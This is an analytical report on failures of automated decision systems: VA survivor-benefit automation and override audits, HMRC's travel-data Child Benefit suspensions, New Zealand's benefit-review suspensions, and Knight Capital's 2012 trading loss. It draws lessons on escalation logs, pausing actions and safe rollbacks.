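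| Recommendation | VBA's reply | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make automated decisions and letters comply with the law and VBA's own guidance | Agreed in part | 31 October 2026 | Open |
| Revise the automated checklist so that these decisions receive the same scrutiny as manual ones | Agreed, but rejected any suggestion that the checklists must be identical | 30 April 2026 | Closed 8 July 2026 |
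| Ask the department's lawyers whether the plan complies with the PACT Act, and correct it if necessary | Agreed in principle | 30 June 2026 | Closed 8 July 2026 |

The closure dates come from VA OIG's web page for the review, and VA OIG's *All Reports* still listed the first recommendation as open in mid-October.

In response to that recommendation, VBA insisted that its automated decisions met all legal requirements and that only the letters needed changes to follow procedural guidance. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But its own pension staff had agreed in spring 2025 with VA OIG's conclusions about evidence and favourable findings. VBA planned to move to a new platform, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and then add fuller explanations, dates for the evidence and updated favourable findings.

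One of the deficiencies disappeared because the department changed the standard. In March 2025, the month of VA OIG's briefing, the department removed from its manual the requirement for a long explanation, whether a decision was automated or made by staff. VA OIG accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that staff must add detail when a case needs it and that the software can't identify those cases.

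In August 2022, the department's lawyers advised that the principles in the PACT Act were aspirational because the act uses "should" throughout. In their view, the act did not prevent the department from paying certain survivor benefits automatically.

VBA also objected to the sampling, citing "significant concerns" about how VA OIG had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. It complained that the report did not compare them with the other claims. VA OIG answered that it had never reached that conclusion. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so it sampled more hypertension claims to check, then weighted the results to match those claims' share of the total. It had shown VBA the method at the start of the review and heard no objection.

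The published figures allow the comparison VBA wanted. Each hypertension claim in the sample represents about 12 grants, and each of the others about 90. The nine wrong payments therefore project to 418 grants only if five were in the hypertension group and four in the other. Each group had 80 claims, so the wrong payment rates were 6% for hypertension claims and 5% for the others, which is no evidence of a real difference. The objection also does not affect the main finding, because every decision in both groups had a deficiency.

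### Correcting past decisions

None of the three recommendations covers finding the survivors VBA has already paid wrongly. The pulmonary hypertension error should be fairly easy to search for, because VBA could list every grant where the death certificate mentions that condition and the veteran's only matching disability was ordinary hypertension. Other errors, such as failing to verify that the claimant was eligible, might require someone to read the file. If 5% of grants led to a wrong payment, staff reading all 8,100 files would read about 19 files without a wrong payment for each one that had one.

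The department can't cancel a wrong grant as soon as it finds one. A disability lawyer told Public Radio East that the department must first propose to end the benefit, and the survivor then has a limited time to request a hearing. To set aside any favourable findings in the original decision, the department must also show a clear and unmistakable error.

Reversing all the wrong grants in one step would deprive survivors of these rights. Software could still find the affected claims and draft the notices in a batch, but each survivor needs an individual decision. Some may qualify after all, for example if a doctor can connect the two conditions. Payments presumably continue in the meantime, so a fair procedure adds to the cost of detecting an error late.

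The department may be unable to recover money it has overpaid. According to Lostritto, it can't treat an overpayment as a debt if its own administrative error was the sole cause, meaning the survivor neither knew nor should have known that the award was wrong. In other cases, a survivor who was not at fault can ask the department to waive the debt because of financial hardship. In the earlier damage formula, r is close to zero for most of these overpayments. Underpayments are easier to correct because the department can pay the survivor what it owes.

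### Records of staff overrides

VBA also has software that leaves the decision to a person. Staff who decide veterans' own disability claims use a program that calculates ratings and warns them about possible mistakes. They can override a warning or a calculated result but must record a justification. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (27 May 2026) examined five kinds of override.

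| Override | What the employee overrides | What the employee must record |
|---|---|---|
| Reexamination | A warning that regulations limit repeat medical examinations | A reason from a list |
| Pyramiding | A warning that two ratings may cover the same disability | A written explanation |
| Housebound | A warning that the veteran may qualify for an extra payment | A reason from a list |
| Evaluation builder | The calculated diagnostic code or disability percentage | A reason from a list and a written explanation |
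| Effective date builder | The suggested date on which benefits begin | An override rule and a written explanation |

VBA had published nothing on what makes a justification valid. When VA OIG asked, the responsible office replied that a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". VA OIG applied that definition to a sample of 244 overrides from April to September 2024 and estimated that about 9,900 of the 50,800 overrides in that period (19%) were unwarranted or badly justified. The override itself was wrong in about 5,200 of them. In the other 4,700, the employee was right to override the software but gave an invalid reason.

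About 75% of reexamination overrides and 36% of pyramiding overrides had errors, compared with none of the 46 sampled in the other three categories. The form of the record doesn't explain the difference, since employees had to write an explanation for pyramiding overrides but only had to choose from a list for housebound overrides, which had no errors.

In one pyramiding case, an employee used the same foot pain to rate a veteran 30% for flat feet and another 10% for plantar fasciitis, a painful condition of the sole. As a result, VBA overpaid about $3,700. A written explanation is useful in such a case only if it names the separate symptom behind each rating. The employee would then have had to write "pain" twice, which would have made the mistake obvious to anyone who read the record.

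The lack of a standard also makes it hard to measure how well staff are doing. VBA found that about 56% of reexamination overrides were accurate, while VA OIG found that 25% were. For evaluation builder overrides, VBA found that about 64% were accurate, while VA OIG judged all 24 in its sample to be warranted. The reviews covered different samples, but gaps this large suggest that the reviewers applied different tests.

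Hardly anyone was reading the override records. In January 2018, VBA assigned its quality teams to review overrides. It dropped the procedures in February 2019, after finding that most overrides were correct and that the lists were slow to sort through, and removed the duty in 2020. The software continued to queue overrides for review. All four offices that VA OIG visited had some waiting since 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000. Some quality staff had no access to the queue, and the rest had to go through it one page at a time.

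An override record should also state whether the override took effect, because VBA's summary report included overrides that employees had reversed before finalising the decision. The report also didn't show whether a quality team had looked at an override, so the record should give the reviewer's name and conclusion. For an AI model, the record would also need the model's version, because an update could change the result that the employee overrode.

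Good records can also expose faults in the software. All 12 effective date overrides in the sample were warranted, so the software had suggested the wrong date each time. VA OIG had already reported in 2025 that this tool produced inaccurate dates. A program that counted justified overrides by type could alert its developers to such a fault without waiting for an audit.

VBA accepted all five of VA OIG's recommendations, which include publishing guidance on valid justifications and restarting the reviews. It planned to issue the guidance by 31 July 2026 and finish the rest between December 2026 and March 2027. In mid-October, VA OIG still listed all five as open.

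## Benefit payments stopped automatically in Britain and New Zealand

In 2025 and 2026, Britain's tax authority and New Zealand's welfare ministry stopped benefit payments when they found mismatches in people's records, instead of continuing to pay while they asked for an explanation. Each cut off thousands of people who were entitled to the money. In Britain, computers compared two sets of records and staff decided to suspend payments, while New Zealand's software applied fixed rules. Neither case involved an AI model.

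### Matching travel records to child benefit claims

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC began a full programme in August 2025 to look for these families in travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the public spending watchdog, describes the process:

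1. HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers.
2. The Home Office compared these with airline passenger records and returned a list of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removed some cases, such as claimants who had died or who worked abroad for the government.
4. For each remaining case it started an enquiry, stopped the payments immediately, and gave the claimant a month to prove that they lived in the UK.

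Airlines submit passenger details before a flight, so the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that one family appeared to have emigrated after they missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Britain does not collect border data when people leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems hold no records of people entering. The matching therefore depended on finding a return flight, so parents who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear to be still abroad.

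Northern Ireland had the worst results, because many residents return home by flying into the Republic of Ireland and crossing the land border. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were entitled to the benefit (Marks, 2026).

HMRC knew that a missing return journey did not prove anything. The Home Office had advised that the travel data were only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But staff made these decisions before hearing from the claimant, and without the check that had removed the most doubtful cases in the pilot.

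### The check that HMRC dropped

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If the claimant seemed to have kept a job in the UK, HMRC continued the payments. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible.

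The full programme kept the other early checks but moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time. Temporary staff replaced them, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for these staff. Operational staff, analysts and policy staff made the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

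Two other changes made matters worse. The travel data now covered possible absences over five years instead of 12 months, so some parents had to explain an absence that had ended before the child was born. HMRC noticed the longer period only after the programme had started. It also sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, without testing the letter beforehand.

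In the autumn, HMRC ran a simpler PAYE check on the suspended cases and restored 5,327 payments. If it had run this check before suspending payments, those families would not have lost their money. About 9,000 other entitled families would still have had their payments suspended, because PAYE can't confirm the residence of a parent who is self-employed or has no job. In the pilot, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. HMRC considered this a good result because about half of the claimants in its other Child Benefit enquiries were entitled.

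### How many families were entitled

PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 families by the end of December. Another 5,637 enquiries were still open, and the remaining 1,109 families had been found ineligible. HMRC has since replaced these figures.

| Position at | Published | Entitled | Not entitled | Unresolved |
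|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | January 2026 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| End of December 2025, corrected | September 2026 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | September 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

According to the latest figures, from Marks, about 61% of the suspended families were entitled to the benefit, down from 72% in the first count. Part of the difference arose because HMRC had wrongly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's March letter to Parliament.

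The order in which HMRC closed the cases also distorted the early figures, because entitled families had a reason to reply quickly and those who had left often did not. Between December and July, the corrected count of entitled families rose by 1,600, while the count of ineligible families rose by 8,300. A department that judges such a programme by its first few months of closed cases will therefore probably underestimate how many of its suspensions were correct.

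The final figures are uncertain in both directions. From late October, HMRC let claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have accepted some who didn't. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled. By July, HMRC had already moved about 300 people out of the ineligible group as it reconsidered its decisions.

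### Suspending first or asking first

The authorities had reasons to stop the payments first. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million a year, 2% of what it spends on the benefit. Every week of delay adds to an overpayment, and HMRC is probably less likely to recover money from someone who has left the country. A suspension also gives the claimant a reason to answer. HMRC expected suspensions to affect fewer than 1% of recipients and thought they were better than asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their claims regularly. It described the effect on entitled families as a "small additional administrational burden".

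Australia's Robodebt scheme had already shown the danger of making people disprove a mismatch. Between 2015 and 2019, the government spread people's annual income evenly across the year and compared this with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported nothing. The government demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that lawyers had advised officials before it began that it would need new legislation. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, which it had to refund. It also agreed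 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and a further A$475 million in 2025.

The British scheme concerned current payments, so claimants needed recent documents rather than old payslips. Asking for these before stopping payments would have cost HMRC little. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £180 over four weeks. If HMRC had paid all 9,300 ineligible families for another four weeks and recovered none of it, it would have lost about £1.7 million. That is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC said it saved from the first rollout. Most of those savings come from payments HMRC would otherwise have made over the following years, which it would still have avoided. Three more months of payments would have cost about £5.4 million, or 9% of the savings.

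The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing between the two. Let q be the chance that a mismatch means the person is ineligible, a the money lost by paying them while the office asks, and s the harm that a suspension does to someone who is entitled, beyond the missing payments themselves. Suspending first is worthwhile only if

q × a > (1 − q) × s, or equivalently s < a × q / (1 − q).

With a at £180, the rule gives the following limits.

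| Group | Share found ineligible | Suspend first only if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% | £281 |
| First rollout | 39% | £115 |
| Northern Ireland, first rollout | 10% | £20 |

If HMRC can recover half of the overpayments, each limit falls by half. Four weeks without the money might be a minor nuisance to a family on a good salary, but a family that misses a rent payment as a result could easily lose more than £115. HMRC can't tell from a flight record which kind of family it is dealing with.

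Since March 2026, HMRC has checked PAYE records before contacting claimants and given them at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It has also added ferry and rail journeys to the data, excluded Northern Ireland residents who travelled to the Republic, and cut the number of documents it requires as evidence from four to two. In the first weeks, it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

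According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. The final ineligible share will be higher if entitled families are again replying sooner than ineligible ones. HMRC expects to save less over five years than the £350 million it first estimated, and may again extend the period covered by the travel data to make up some of the difference. It has promised to exclude absences that ended before the claim began, which would prevent one of the errors made in 2025.

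### Two faults in New Zealand

New Zealand's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, in force since 2 March 2026, requires the Ministry of Social Development to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. According to the explanatory note to the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill*, the plan was for automated decision-making to handle parts of these reviews. The ministry asks people to confirm their circumstances and suspends their payments if they do not respond in time. It expects to check about 330,000 people a year.

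The first fault was in the law. The ministry intended pensioners to keep their Winter Energy Payment, an extra payment during the colder months, even if they missed the deadline for their review. But the Act did not provide for this, and the software suspended the payment. Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days*, an account of the ministry's internal review, reports that nobody had obtained an explicit decision on the point. A test of the software against the law would have found nothing wrong, a weakness it would have shared with the American checklist that compared automated benefit decisions with their own rules. Software repeats such an error in every case. A clerk applying the Act by hand would also have had to stop the payment, but might have asked a colleague whether this was really meant to happen.

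The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives the number of affected pensioners as 16,270. The ministry first counted 14,862, then found two groups it had missed. Any report of 16,720 probably has two digits swapped. The highest arrears for a single person were NZ$301.06.

The second fault was a backlog, which would have occurred even if the Act had protected the Winter Energy Payment. The ministry had expected about a third of people to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. Only about 46% of reviews came in online, and a software patch disrupted the emails that told people they had a letter waiting. Staff fell behind, and the ministry suspended payments to people whose replies it had not yet processed.

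The automation was involved in this fault because it counted forms that staff had not yet processed as missing replies. If the system had recorded when each reply arrived and suspended payments only for people who had not sent one, a backlog would have delayed the reviews without stopping anyone's payments.

The backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 people receiving supplementary payments, such as help with housing costs. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Some people had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. The arrears came to about NZ$850,000 for main benefits and NZ$1.7 million for supplementary payments, which together make up the roughly NZ$2.5 million in the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. That total excludes the Winter Energy Payment arrears.

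Both faults affected some pensioners. The Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* describes Tom Evison, 84, who handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before the deadline. On 28 July the ministry stopped his Disability Allowance because it had not processed the documents. It also stopped his Winter Energy Payment because the law did not protect that payment. His fortnightly payment was about NZ$200 short.

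### From the first query to the senior leaders

A member of staff noticed the Winter Energy Payment problem almost immediately.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Winter Energy Payments begin |
| 30 April | A staff member asks why the ministry has suspended the payment for people under review |
| May to July | Staff, recipients and MPs' offices raise more questions, and the ministry replies that the system is working as intended under the law |
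| 13 August | Senior leaders learn of the full problem |
| Mid-August | The ministry clears the separate processing backlog |
| 10 September | The ministry publishes its review |

The query took 105 days to reach someone who could act on it. The replies sent during that time were correct about the software, which was doing what the law required. But staff handled each question as a separate case, so nobody saw that many people were asking the same thing.

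### Designing an escalation log

An escalation log for the ministry would need the fields below. The entries show how staff might have filled them in for the first query.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who reported it, and when | A staff member, 30 April |
| Affected case | A link to the suspension in the action log |
| What the reporter expected | The payment should continue because this person receives a pension |
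| Did the action follow the rule? | Yes |
| Did the rule do what policy-makers intended? | Unknown, sent to the policy team |
| Group | Winter Energy Payment suspended after a missed review |
| Owner | A named manager |
| Deadline | 7 May |
| Decision and reasons | Blank until the owner decides |
| Suspensions paused? | Yes or no, with the date |

The most important feature of the log is that it records both whether the system followed its rule and whether the rule served the policy's purpose. "Working as intended" answered only the first question. The staff who run a system can usually answer that one, but the second requires someone who knows what the policy was for. The owner should not be able to close a report until both questions have an answer.

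Staff should group reports by the payment affected and the reason for the action, since people describe the same fault in different words. The groups must also be narrow enough to reveal a fault in one programme. In Britain, calls about the travel data programme rose sharply, but complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not. If an AI model made the decisions, its errors might have little in common, so staff should also group reports by model version and type of decision.

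A review can be set to start when the log reaches a certain number of complaints. If a share f of affected people make complaints that reach the log, a threshold of k complaints will be met after about k / f people have been affected. If that share is one in 500, a threshold of three is met after about 1,500 suspensions, and a threshold of 20 after about 10,000. The threshold should be low for a new rule, because a false alarm takes only a few hours of a policy officer's time.

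A call rate is more useful than a call count when an office receives thousands of calls anyway. For example, the National Audit Office compared HMRC's weekly calls about the programme with the number of open enquiries.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
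| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

The share had not gone above 10% before the week of 29 September. If HMRC had set a trigger at that level and paused on 6 October, it would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions, well over half the total. Pausing to check a sample of cases would have taken little effort, though the right trigger is easier to choose in hindsight and many of the callers may have been ineligible.

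Each error report should have a named owner, a deadline and a way to pause new suspensions. HMRC realised in mid-October that it had a problem, but it opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other and didn't stop until the end of the month. A named owner with the authority to pause new suspensions could have stopped sooner. The owner should not need to prove a fault first, because a pause is easy to undo. In New Zealand, the largest arrears for a single pensioner had built up at about NZ$20 a week, so the ministry would have risked little by continuing to pay while it checked. If the owner misses the deadline, the report should go to someone more senior. Someone still has to read the report and act on it. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to act on automatic alerts in 2012.

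The action log has to support all this. Ministry staff went through about 51,000 files individually to find out how many people the backlog had affected. At ten minutes each, that would take 8,500 hours. If the system had stored the reason for every suspension and whether a reply had arrived, one search would have listed the people affected. The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk AI systems, but a benefits office has good reason to keep logs for any system that can stop a payment.

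### What the log could have changed

If the ministry had used this log with a trigger of three reports, the question about what the policy intended would have gone to the policy team on 30 April, with an answer due on 7 May. A prompt and correct answer could have ended the problem in the second week. If the policy team had instead given the wrong answer, the third report had arrived at the end of May, and a review had corrected the mistake by 5 June, senior leaders would still have known ten weeks sooner. If the 16,270 suspensions came at a steady rate between 30 April and 13 August, a pause on 5 June would have prevented about 10,700 of them.

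The log could not have prevented the first suspensions, because it works only after someone has noticed an error, and it could not have corrected the Act. An owner who ordered staff to keep paying might have been told that this was unlawful. But the ministry restored the payments while its review was still recommending a change in the law, which suggests that there was a lawful way to do so. The ministry could probably also have postponed the reviews of pensioners for a few weeks, since the Act had been in force for only two months and allowed 52 weeks for each review.

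The log would also miss people who never complain. A pensioner who receives several payments as one sum might not notice that it is NZ$40 short, or might assume the ministry is right. To find such cases, the ministry would need to telephone a random sample of the people whose payments it has suspended, including those who have not contacted it.

The backlog needed a different control, a count of unprocessed replies whose deadlines were less than a week away. Complaints would eventually have revealed the backlog, but the ministry could have seen it earlier with this count. A rising count would have been a reason to postpone the deadlines.

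Waatea News reports that the review recommended protecting the Winter Energy Payment in law, checking more carefully that legislation matches policy, monitoring complaints after a launch, and having independent people challenge workload forecasts. Monitoring complaints will matter more if New Zealand's Parliament passes the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, which would extend the yearly reviews to more kinds of benefit and use automated decision-making for some other reviews as well.

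### What back payment does not repair

Both authorities eventually paid each person everything they were owed, so the damage formula would treat these suspensions as almost fully reversible. But the formula measures damage to the organisation that made the mistake, and here most of the damage was to other people.

A family that covers a missing payment with an overdraft still has to pay the bank's charges after the money arrives. Evison described his missing NZ$200 as a week's groceries. He got it back the following week, but some British families waited much longer. HMRC had settled 93% of entitled families' cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting at least two months after their payments stopped. For two children, nine weeks of Child Benefit at the 2026–27 rates is about £405. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office the average wait because it did not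 have the data.

Claimants also spent time proving that the authorities were wrong. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, and claimants had to collect bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors. Some found the requests for such private documents distressing.

Compensation has covered very little of this. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC has noted that complaints and compensation remained low, but people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and many may not have thought it worth filling in another form. New Zealand's Social Security Act provides no compensation for a wrongful suspension, so the ministry's legal duty ended when it paid the arrears.

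## Knight Capital's failed rollback in 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes, whereas the British and New Zealand errors built up over weeks and months. One of Knight's rollback attempts made the problem worse. The software followed fixed instructions and was not an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (October 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

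Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in SMARS, a program that received customers' orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to exchanges, often as several smaller orders. It developed in four steps:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and told it to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. If anything activated Power Peg now, it would not know when to stop.
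3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. A flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, would activate the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and planned to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

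The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If Knight had created a new flag, the missed server would probably have rejected the orders or handled them normally.

### The e-mails and the 45 minutes

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automatic e-mails to a group of Knight's staff in response to orders that some customers had placed for early trading. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

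Nobody acted on these messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The word "disabled" may also have sounded reassuring to anyone who knew that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. But a message about a discontinued function was a reason to check the servers, and Knight still had time to do so.

Sending an alert for every rejected order would probably have produced too many to read. A better rule would pick out error messages that the system has never sent before, or has not sent for months, and assign each one to a named person. Since SMARS started trading at a fixed time, Knight could also have required that person to clear the alert first, so that an unread message would have delayed the start.

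When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth sent out orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

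### Why the rollback spread the fault

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. They had recently installed new code, so they removed it from the seven servers that had received it.

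Rolling back was a natural thing to try, because the old software had run for years without this problem. But incoming orders now carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on the old software.

| Time | Seven servers | Eighth server | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Old code, Power Peg unused | Old code, Power Peg unused | None |
| Market open on 1 August | New code, working correctly | Old code, Power Peg running | Arriving |
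| After the rollback | Old code, Power Peg running | Old code, Power Peg running | Arriving |

If the servers shared the orders equally, the rollback raised the proportion of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. The SEC did not say when the rollback happened, so how much of the loss it caused is unknown.

A safe rollback would have begun by stopping SMARS. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so ten minutes of diagnosis cost around $100 million. With SMARS off, a mistaken repair would only have delayed the restart. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* reports that Knight asked some clients to send their orders elsewhere that morning. This reduced the number of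 new orders but probably didn't affect the orders Power Peg was already repeating.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the system. An order router that sends nothing may annoy customers and lose some business, but New Zealand's software harmed pensioners when it stopped paying them. An organisation should therefore decide in advance what its system will do during an investigation and who can order it to do so.

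Knight's staff also needed to know which version of the software each server was running. A program can check this by calculating a short fingerprint from the files on each machine and comparing the results. The eighth server's fingerprint would have differed from the other seven, so staff could have disconnected that server and kept the seven that were working.

The next requirement is to confirm that the earlier version is safe under current conditions. A version that worked last month may be unsafe if its inputs have since changed. Knight would have had to remove the flag from incoming orders, or block the orders that carried it, before returning to the old code. Similarly, a company that restores last month's AI model for approving invoices but keeps this month's instructions and database connections may be running a combination it has never tested.

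Finally, the company should rehearse the rollback on a copy of the system, using realistic inputs. In Knight's case, sending one flagged order to a test server with the old code would have shown the endless repetition. It is also sensible to restart the real system on one server with a low trading limit, in case the rehearsal missed something.

### Why most of the trades stood

Rolling back the software could not reverse the trades Knight had already made. Each trade had a counterparty who might already have acted on it. Suppose a trader sold Knight 1,000 shares at $11 and then bought replacements elsewhere at $10.50. If the exchange cancelled only the sale to Knight, the trader would be left with 1,000 unwanted shares that had cost $10,500.

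Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades under their "clearly erroneous" rules. The New York Stock Exchange's rule, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010), relied mainly on price. For an error in a single stock priced at $25 or less, a trade met the threshold if its price was at least 10% away from a reference price, normally the price of the last trade before the error. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks within five minutes, the threshold was 30%, and nobody could appeal the exchange's decision. The exchange could use a lower threshold if its own systems failed, but not if a member's systems did.

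These provisions were part of a trial due to end on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's error. The exchange had applied on 20 July to extend it, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012). If the trial had lapsed, the exchange would have regained some of its earlier discretion to cancel trades.

Reuters' *NYSE says reviewing trades in 148 symbols* (2012) reported that the exchange was reviewing trades in 148 stocks. The exchange cancelled some trades in only six of them. Daily Maverick reported that the exchange used the opening price as the reference. For Wizzard, one of the six, it cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A trade at $4.60, about 28% above that, stood.

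Most of Knight's trades were probably much closer to the normal price than that. The final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions Knight had built up. This is only a rough guide to the prices, because Knight must also have lost money on shares it both bought and sold during the 45 minutes. The basic error was trading far too often, which a rule based on price does not measure.

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, defended the result. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she argued that clear rules for cancelling trades had given the market certainty. The rules also left the cost with the firm that had made the mistake, although some traders profited from it by luck.

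Knight therefore had to sell the shares it had bought in error and buy back those it had sold. A day later, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013, its parent company combined with another trading company, GETCO.

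### The cancellation rules since 2022

US exchanges now rely more on preventing trades at extreme prices than on cancelling them afterwards. Since 2013, they have used price bands, which set upper and lower limits around a stock's recent price and are meant to prevent trades outside them. On 1 October 2022, the exchanges largely stopped reviewing trades made within the bands during the main session, according to MIAX's *New Clearly Erroneous Execution Rule 2621 Effective October 1, 2022* (2022).

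The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022) lists the exceptions. An exchange can still review a trade if the bands did not apply to it, if a fault in the exchange's systems allowed it outside the bands, or, in certain cases, if the bands were based on a wrong price. For example, if a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, the new share should be worth about $50. If it mistakenly opens at $5, the bands might run from $4.50 to $5.50 and permit only wrong prices. The exchange can also review trades made before and after the main session.

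The New York Stock Exchange still treats its own faults differently from a member's. In January 2023, it failed to hold opening auctions for some stocks, so the first trades had no price bands. It then declared some of those trades void, according to its account in Markets Media. A firm with a fault like Knight's could not rely on that exception. Its trades within the bands would stand, and it could lose 7% without trading outside a 10% band.

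### The limits Knight did not have

The main protection against another such error is therefore a limit within the trading firm. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, required brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have such limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

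| What the rule required | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed a preset capital limit for the firm | Limits for some accounts and trading groups | A firm-wide limit that stopped orders automatically |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Manage the risks of software changes and faults | Written installation procedures in other groups | A second check of installations in SMARS, and instructions for serious incidents |
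| Review the controls regularly | Periodic reviews | An assessment of what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected. If the $6.65 billion position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed that limit within the first second. But the limit was not connected to SMARS, and the program Knight used to monitor positions sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had to watch the screen and remember each account's limit.

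At the same steady rate, even a much looser automatic limit of $100 million across the firm would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million. Knight already had the technology, since one of its trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when they lost too much money.

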